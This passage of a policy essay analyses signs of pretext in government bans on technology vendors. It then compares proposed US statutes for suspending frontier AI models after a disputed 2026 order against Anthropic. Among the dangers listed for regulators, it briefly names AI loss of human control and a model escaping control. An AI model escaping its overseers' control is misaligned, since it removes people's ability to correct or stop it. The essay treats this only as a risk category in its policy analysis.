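The dates of the supporting documents can also help. Everything the Pentagon produced to support the designation was dated 2 March or later, except for a contractor's background report on Anthropic dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth's threat. Lin found that this report contained no evidence of the alleged risks.

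In court the government also cited an internal memo in which Amodei criticised the Pentagon. The memo can't have been one of Hegseth's reasons, because it became public only on 4 March, after he had signed. Lawyers for sincere officials also look for extra arguments after a lawsuit begins, so a late reason is suspicious mainly when the original one has failed. Here the original reason had largely failed, because the government dropped its claim that Anthropic's live access to Claude was the danger.

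### Payments and outside support

A price for lifting a ban is moderate evidence of another motive, provided that the payment, unlike a remedy, does nothing about the danger.

Support from people with no stake in the ban is the best evidence of sincerity available to outsiders, but only if those people reached their view independently, and often they did not. Japan, Britain and Germany all decided on Huawei under American pressure to exclude it and Chinese pressure to admit it, so their decisions were not three independent judgments of whether its equipment was dangerous.

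Experts may also rely on the same reports and share the outlook of their profession. In a survey by CSIS, a Washington think tank, 67 per cent of thought leaders in Asia and Europe supported banning Huawei from their own 5G markets. Among the American experts surveyed, 42 per cent of those in national security and 16 per cent of those in business wanted to ban trade in telecoms components. This gap suggests that experts' answers depend partly on what they are trained to worry about. A technical finding is stronger evidence than expert opinion because others can repeat the test.

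A lack of outside support is weaker evidence, since the government may be unable to share what it knows.

### The cases against the signs

In this table, "yes" always counts towards pretext, and "no" means that little evidence of the sign has become public. The weights assume that each sign takes its typical form.

| Sign | Weight | Huawei (US bans) | Kaspersky (US bans) | ZTE | TikTok | Pentagon and Anthropic | June order |
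|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory conduct after the finding | Strong | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recent criticism | Weak | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Partly |
| Hostile statements | Weak | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Wider than the danger | Moderate | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Similar vendors spared | Moderate | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
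| Skipped steps | Weak | No | No | No | In the delays | Yes | Disputed |
| A price unrelated to the danger | Moderate | Floated | No | Partly | Yes | Disputed | No |
| No outside support for the reason | Moderate | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Disputed |

Counting the entries in a column would repeat the mistake in the worked example. The Pentagon's column has the strongest evidence of pretext, even after allowing for signs with a shared cause, because it includes contradictory conduct by the official who wrote the finding. The signs of pretext in the TikTok and ZTE cases mostly concern how those bans ended rather than why they were imposed.

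### When both motives are real

The worked example treated every ban as either pretextual or sincere, but many bans have mixed motives. Signs of anger are much better evidence that officials were angry than that they had no real security concern, because people can be angry with a company and afraid of it at the same time.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 bans were pretextual, 300 had mixed motives and 600 were sincere. Recent criticism and insults occur together in 45 per cent of the pretextual bans, 45 per cent of the mixed ones and 10 per cent of the sincere ones. That makes 240 bans with both signs, of which 45 are pretextual, 135 mixed and 60 sincere. An observer who sees both signs can be 75 per cent confident that something besides security played a part, but only 19 per cent confident that the security reason was false. Many arguments about pretext mistakenly treat evidence that other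 motives played a part as proof that the security reason was false.

A mixed ban might have happened even without the ministry's grudge. If the ministry would have imposed 90 of the 135 mixed bans anyway, the grudge made the difference in the other 45 and in all 45 pretextual bans. That is 90 of the 240 bans, or 38 per cent. This is usually the figure that matters to the company, because it is the probability that the company lost its business over the grudge.

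The question must be whether officials *would* have imposed the ban anyway. Lin cited an earlier appeals court ruling that the government does not meet its burden by showing that it *could* have reached the same decision. Officials can cite some risk in almost every vendor, so nearly any ban could have happened anyway. To show that they would have imposed it without the quarrel, officials need evidence such as a draft from before the quarrel or a similar ban on a company that never criticised them.

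Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum before Amodei publicly refused, which is some evidence that a silent refusal would have led to the same result. But the ultimatum came after Amodei's essay and newspaper interview, so either could still have been a cause.

### What surveys and trade data add

Studies of how governments use security reasons help an observer estimate the prior probability of pretext, but they can't reveal the motive behind a particular ban. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *QRs Notified with a GATT Article XXI Defense* (2015) reprinted a count of the import and export restrictions that WTO members had reported. Of roughly 780 restrictions, governments cited the security exception for 89 and the general exceptions, which cover matters such as public health, for 593. They gave more than one legal justification for only 5.3 per cent. Mixed motives are surely more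 common than that, so official justifications are a poor guide to how many motives a government had.

Security reasons have become more common in at least one field, green industrial policy. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade measures, found that the share of EU policies in this field citing security rose from 17 to 34 per cent, while the share citing climate fell from 42 to 25 per cent. Europe may have faced more danger, or officials may have found security the easier argument to win, but the figures alone don't show which.

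There is some evidence that retaliation has also become more common. Evenett, Martín Espejo and colleagues (2025) found a break around 2020, after which geopolitical risk and tit-for-tat retaliation played a greater role in driving industrial policy. This is a reason not to start with a very low prior for retaliation when one rival state bans another's products. The finding is less useful for judging a ban on a domestic critic, and much of the policy in such data consists of subsidies, not bans.

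Governments also often admit to economic aims. Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *The return of industrial policy in data*, found that strategic competitiveness was the motive governments gave most often in 2023. Officials who can openly say they are helping domestic firms don't need a pretext. The temptation to use one is strongest under laws that require a security finding, as the laws behind most American vendor bans do.

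Public opinion research shows why the security label is attractive. In an online experiment, 498 people who did not use TikTok read about a national ban framed as a matter of either national security or free speech. People who perceived a security threat were more likely to support the ban, but only if they had read the security version. Worries about free speech reduced support in both groups. The framing therefore affected which concerns influenced support, though a ban would not have taken away an app these participants used.

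*Trading with the Enemy?* (Beesley and Oak, 2020) describes a nationally representative experiment in Ukraine, which was already in conflict with Russia. Some of the information participants received about how trade affects security risks made them more optimistic about the effects of trading with Russia. So officials can use security arguments for trade as well as against it, even when the partner is an enemy.

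The public also cares about more than security. *U.S. Public Opinion and Government Regulation of Foreign Social Media Apps* surveyed Americans on which foreign apps the government should ban. Respondents were less inclined to ban apps with strong privacy protection, but they also cared about jobs and whether the other country admitted American apps. Their views varied little across groups. Politicians who mix security with trade in a ban may therefore be giving voters what they want, and a ban's popularity is not independent evidence that the product is dangerous.

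### Secret evidence

Defenders of a suspicious-looking ban can always reply that classified evidence would explain it. In *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis similarly note that in trade disputes, the right moment to act may depend on privileged information that its holders are unwilling to disclose. For example, an intelligence service might intercept a message about a router maker the day after the company's chief executive publicly criticizes the minister, and outsiders would see only the criticism and the ban.

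Sincere bans can rest on secret evidence, which makes some signs of pretext more common among them and so lowers those signs' likelihood ratios. Secret evidence can account for odd timing, a thin public file, late notice to the company or the choice of one vendor over another. But it can't explain why officials would pursue a new contract with a supposed saboteur, or list the company's dealings with the press among the dangers.

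The objection is stronger for the June order than for the Pentagon's designation. Lutnick's letter cited use by foreign military intelligence, the kind of danger an American agency might know about but be unable to describe publicly. The Pentagon's lawyers rested their case on Anthropic's hostility, most of which was public.

An observer who can't see the secret evidence should give less weight to the signs it affects, but not ignore them. If observers ignored them, officials could clear themselves of suspicion just by mentioning a classified file.

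### Careful officials

The other objection is that these signs expose only careless officials. The government's census case failed because emails survived, and Michael wrote his complaint about the press into the finding. A more disciplined official would have left no such evidence. Observers also learn what a pretext looks like from the cases that came to light, so they probably overestimate how often pretexts leave traces.

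In the worked example, neither criticism nor insults appear in 50 of the 200 pretextual bans and 600 of the 800 sincere ones, so a clean record lowers the chance of pretext from 20 to 8 per cent. If dishonest ministers learn to wait a few months and avoid insults, so that 150 of their 200 bans look clean, the chance of pretext in a clean case rises to 150 out of 750, or 20 per cent, and a clean record is no longer evidence of sincerity. Kaspersky's nearly empty column in the table is less reassuring than it looks, because no court examined the evidence behind the government's warnings.

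A minister cannot hide some signs of pretext without giving up much of what he wanted from the ban. To make the ban look thoroughly sincere, he would have to commission an honest study before acting, apply the same rule to his allies' products and accept a milder measure if it would work. A broad law, such as the one behind the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, makes pretext easier to hide.

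## What pretext risk means for a government power to restrict frontier models

A government that can switch off a dangerous AI model can also switch off the model of a company it dislikes, and the two orders may be worded the same way. This is a problem for honest officials too. The people who cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 probably feared the models, but the administration's quarrel with Anthropic gave outsiders good reason to doubt that. A power has legitimacy when people, including those who lose from a particular use of it, accept it as rightly held and fairly used. When companies think an order is illegitimate, they comply only as far as they must and prepare to avoid the next one.

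### Developers who report dangers and vendors who set limits

Developers usually learn about a model's dangers first, because they test it before anyone else can. A developer that expects officials to use its findings against it has a reason to test less or write less down. On 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called an earlier version of Mythos perhaps the most emblematic evidence of AI's power and risks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* opens with that essay. Another chief executive might conclude that it is safer to keep quiet about a model's risks.

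Nobody has shown that a developer has hidden a danger since June. Anthropic promised to report more, including significant jailbreaks, but it did so while an order was in force, so the promise is weak evidence of what it will volunteer later. Amazon's experience may also discourage reports, since its warning led Commerce to restrict two models made by a company in which Amazon had invested billions.

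Vendors that restrict how customers use their products face a related problem. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling lets the Pentagon treat an openly stated limit as a supply chain risk, so a vendor that wants military work is safer without one. No vendor is known to have dropped a limit because of the ruling, and Hegseth had already demanded "any lawful use" terms in January. If Congress wrote the limits into law, vendors would not need them in their contracts. Amodei proposes something like this in his essay, including rules that would put autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts, legislation and senior officers.

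### Foreign customers and the next warning

Canada's government had gained access to Mythos only earlier in June (Rieger and Soltys, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere competes with Anthropic and would gain if customers left American suppliers, but other Canadian commentators also worried about relying on American technology. When the order was first eased, on 26 June, only American organisations regained access, so allies had to wait until it was fully withdrawn.

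The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, predicted that the order would persuade other countries to build their own models or find other partners. That is plausible, but building a frontier model takes years and billions of dollars, and complaints in June are not evidence that anyone has switched.

Credibility matters most where a government can't give orders, as with allies, foreign companies and people who run downloaded models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington warns a foreign hospital network about a dangerous flaw in its AI model. Replacing the model would cost $6 million, and the flaw, if real, would do $10 million of damage. The hospitals should replace the model if they think the warning is more than 60 per cent likely to be true. They would do so if they trusted Washington enough to put the likelihood at 80 per cent, but not if earlier warnings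 that looked like punishment or trade policy had lowered it to 50 per cent, even if this warning were sincere.

| Effect | What has happened | What people predict or fear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report fewer dangers | No known case; Anthropic promised to report more | Developers will test less or keep results off paper |
| Vendors drop limits on use | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic after it kept two limits | Others will give up their limits or avoid government work |
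| Foreign customers leave | They lost both models for more than two weeks, and some called for alternatives | Governments will pay for models that Washington can't switch off |
| People discount the next warning | More than 80 security executives and experts opposed the June order | Allies will ignore a real danger |

### The case against having the power

R Street argues that export controls can't work on a model people use over the internet. Inspectors can trace a chip by its serial number and visit the building where it should be, but a cloud provider has little more on a user than an email address and an IP address, which is easy to disguise. An American could also pass the model's answers to someone abroad. And once officials have used the power against one company, any later administration can use it against another it finds inconvenient.

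*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Michael Aaron Cody, 2026) supports its case with earlier attempts to control software. In the 1990s American officials classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption software. They moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's controls in 1996, after it became clear that they couldn't stop published mathematics from spreading. Commerce later withdrew a proposed rule on hacking software because its vague wording also covered legitimate security testing.

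These arguments make a stronger case that officials can't sort users by nationality than that they can't stop a model. Zimmermann's program was already on other people's computers, whereas Fable 5 ran on servers Anthropic controlled and was offline for everyone within about five hours. R Street also ends by asking for "durable and predictable" frameworks, so it objects more to improvised export controls than to rules in general.

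A better objection is that substitutes are available. Cody notes that the order did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Britain's AI Security Institute had seen it complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. But an earlier version of Mythos had succeeded more often, so the two companies' models had overlapping but unequal capabilities. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that restricting access may divert money and attention from repairing the systems that attackers target.

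Other critics distrust the people asking for the power. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei to a drug company that designs approval rules too costly for makers of generic drugs. On this view, safety is a pretext for protecting established AI developers. Amodei has replied that rules he supported exempted less capable models, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Anthropic's June proposal would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds would exempt small firms, but a large developer that gives its models away could still find the rules harder to meet than Anthropic would.

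Commerce has already used the power it claims under export law, so rejecting new legislation would not remove it. Congress would have to take it away. The House-passed Remote Access Security Act would instead give Commerce clear jurisdiction over foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, which would weaken the best legal objection to the June order. Jurisdiction settles whether Commerce may act, but not when it should. Because courts have little room to review export controls, a company punished through them would have few grounds to sue unless Congress added safeguards.

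### The case for a free hand

The argument for a broad executive power is that a capability can't be recalled once it has spread. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, thinks critics underrate this argument, because a government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may act too late. Commerce's letter went out about a day after Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury Secretary, whereas a public rule would have taken months.

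Hoefer distinguishes two tests officials might apply. The first is whether a model materially expands what an adversary can already do. The second is only whether the model has a sensitive capability, even if rival models have it too. He expects agencies to drift towards the second because it is easier to administer, while the first requires up-to-date knowledge of every competing model.

The second test is also much easier to abuse. Nearly every frontier model has some sensitive capability, so an official could pick almost any developer and truthfully cite a danger, just as officials can always cite a Chinese company's exposure to Chinese law as a reason to ban it. The first test gives outsiders something to check. For example, Anthropic's report that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce Amazon's result mattered a great deal under the first test but hardly at all under the second.

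Speed also leaves companies unable to plan. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) argues that people should be able to know the rules in advance, and that officials need clear authority and should treat like cases alike. He points out that the public learned about the order from Anthropic, not the government. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* notes that the president's executive order on testing, signed earlier that month, had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. It adds that the order's voluntary testing programme was not due until July. On paper, Anthropic therefore had no reason to think it needed permission.

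The administration's supporters can answer that a standing regulator burdens every developer, while an emergency order burdens only the one with the dangerous model. David Sacks defended the June order, and in August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. It is consistent to support emergency orders and oppose a standing regulator, but that combination gives officials wide discretion over which developer to restrict and gives developers little warning.

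### Three versions of a statute

Amodei's essay proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could "block or deter deployment" of a model that failed, but only because of those dangers and with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

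Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, offers several ways to provide that protection. A regulator might have to sue to restrict a model, though in an emergency it could impose temporary measures that expire unless a court upholds them. It might be allowed to act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It should also hold equally capable models to the same standards. Anthropic published the framework before Commerce's letter arrived, so it was not a response to the June order, though the company was already fighting the Pentagon.

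On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains this as a present or impending danger that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is not otherwise publicly available, which is close to Hoefer's first test.

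In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill's thresholds are similar, but Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| | June 2026 letter | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | A federal court, on Commerce's petition |
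| What danger is enough | Use by foreign military intelligence, or an emerging technology essential to national security | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Much the same, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
| When officials must prove it | No set point | At a hearing after the order, if the company asks for one | Before any order |
| Outside assessors | None required | Licensed by Commerce | Registered with Commerce, but they certify themselves |
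| Can other federal officials act instead? | Yes | Not on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk | No |

Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

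Hashim attributes these choices to Anthropic's desire to protect itself, as a company that "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch." If he is right, suspected pretext led a developer that had asked for a blocking power to prefer a weaker one, which is one of the better-documented harms of such suspicion. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a weak power, and its June framework had already listed court enforcement as an option. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, describing the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language that didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

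Weak outside assessment gives little protection even to a developer worried about retaliation. A judge deciding whether officials invented a danger needs a report from someone neither side controls, and the government can easily dismiss an auditor who certified itself and was paid by the company.

### What each safeguard blocks and costs

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | Cost in an emergency |
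|---|---|---|
| Public criteria | Choosing a company first and finding a danger later | A new kind of danger may not fit the list |
| Outside assessment | Exaggerating the danger | Testing takes time, and few outsiders may be able to do it |
| Equal treatment | Singling out a critic | Officials have to examine rival models as well |
| Notice and a chance to fix the flaw | Using a curable defect as an excuse | People can misuse the model while the company works |
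| Time limits | Keeping an order in force as leverage | The danger may outlast the order |
| Court review | Retaliation, or an order with no evidence behind it | Delay, if a judge must approve first; some risk to secret sources |
| One exclusive legal route | Switching to a law with weaker safeguards | Officials have no fallback if the law has a gap |

Whether officials should act before or after a judge approves depends on how often they are right. Suppose a suspect model does $20 million of damage a day if officials are right, a shutdown costs $10 million a day if they are wrong, and a judge needs five days to decide which. If officials are right 60 per cent of the time, letting them act first costs $20 million on average and making them wait costs $60 million. If they are right only 20 per cent of the time, acting first costs $40 million and waiting costs $20 million. In this example,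 acting first costs less whenever officials are right more than a third of the time.

People who trust officials will therefore prefer the FRONTIER Act's sequence, and people who distrust them will prefer Anthropic's, even if they agree about the dangers of AI. Quick review lowers the cost of both designs. If the judge took 45 days instead of five, acting first would cost an average of $180 million even if officials were right 60 per cent of the time. The emergency option in Anthropic's June framework is a better compromise than the company's October draft. It lets officials act at once, but the order ends unless a court soon upholds it.

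Two other measures provide some of these safeguards without creating a blocking power. In September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and the government is to set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An audit finished before a dispute between a company and the government would be good evidence of whether a danger the government later claimed was real. But the commitments are voluntary. Hoefer also complains that no published standard links findings from the government's existing tests to particular restrictions, and the same would be true of the audits unless the new standards provide that link.

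China writes rules for categories of technology. In October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which is what Commerce's June letter restricted. A published category makes it harder to single out a company that has criticised the government, and companies can see in advance whether it covers them. But officials can still define a category that only one company fits, or approve a favoured exporter's licence sooner than a critic's. A list is also slow to change when a new danger appears.

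### The June order under the FRONTIER Act

To act on 12 June under *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), Lutnick would have needed a preliminary determination that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk. On the published evidence, Amazon's finding would hardly have met that test, since other public models could do the same thing. Officials would have had to rely on the possibility of a universal jailbreak, which was foreseeable but perhaps not imminent, or on reports that people linked to China had obtained Mythos.

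Under the bill, Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing even a temporary order, unless he explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. The bill sets no minimum period, so officials might have argued that the 90 minutes Anthropic says it got was enough. But the process would have produced a dated document, leaving the two sides less room to disagree about what the government asked for.

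Under the bill, Lutnick could have written a more candid order. The bill lets the Secretary suspend a model for everyone or for particular groups, so he would not have needed a rule about foreigners to take Fable 5 away from Americans. He would have had to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and, if one was possible, the fix. The June letter from Rep. Liccardo's office had asked for most of this, and two of its four signatories, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, later sponsored the bill. Congress would have received a copy of the order and its preliminary basis by 15 June.

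Anthropic could have applied for a hearing at which Commerce had to justify the order with adequate evidence, and it would have been entitled to all the information Lutnick relied on. That provision makes no exception for classified material, so an official with a secret source would have to reveal the source or leave it out of the case. Letting a judge or hearing officer read the material privately would reduce this problem.

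The bill would not necessarily have brought the models back sooner. Commerce would have had 30 days to decide after the hearing request, and a temporary order can last up to 45 days. The actual order lasted 18 days, so Lutnick could have imposed and withdrawn it without defending it. He would have had to publish his reasons for lifting the order, but not the order itself.

Anthropic might also have been unable to go to court in the meantime. The bill bars judges from reviewing a temporary order until a final one replaces it, except for claims that the emergency power or the Secretary's position under the Act is unconstitutional. A company that accepts the law but says officials used it to punish its speech does not clearly fit that exception. Courts might hear the claim anyway, since they are reluctant to assume Congress has barred constitutional claims, as in *Webster v. Doe*. But retaliation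 is the abuse that most needs a quick hearing, so the bill should say that judges can hear these claims before a final order.

The bill is also weak on equal treatment and outside assessment. Its emergency section does not require the Secretary to examine comparable models, and the D.C. Circuit said in DJI's case that the Pentagon need not look for similar cases before listing a company. Licensed evaluators must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary may act without hearing from them. The Secretary must consult one official, an under secretary whom the Secretary appoints.

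Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the models would have stayed online until Commerce persuaded a court. A judge who did not defer to Commerce would have heard that eight other models could reproduce the exploit, and Commerce would probably have lost unless it had better evidence than it has published. If that evidence existed, people could have kept misusing the models while the judge considered it.

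The FRONTIER Act's exclusive route binds everyone in the federal government, including the president, but only when they restrict a model at least in substantial part because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence. He could cite it again, use export law and avoid the Act's notice, hearing and time limits. Anthropic would then have to convince a court that this reason was a pretext for avoiding the statute. Congress could close this gap by covering every order that suspends a model, whatever its stated reason, but it would have to make exceptions for ordinary export controls, such as a ban on sending a model's weights to a hostile army.
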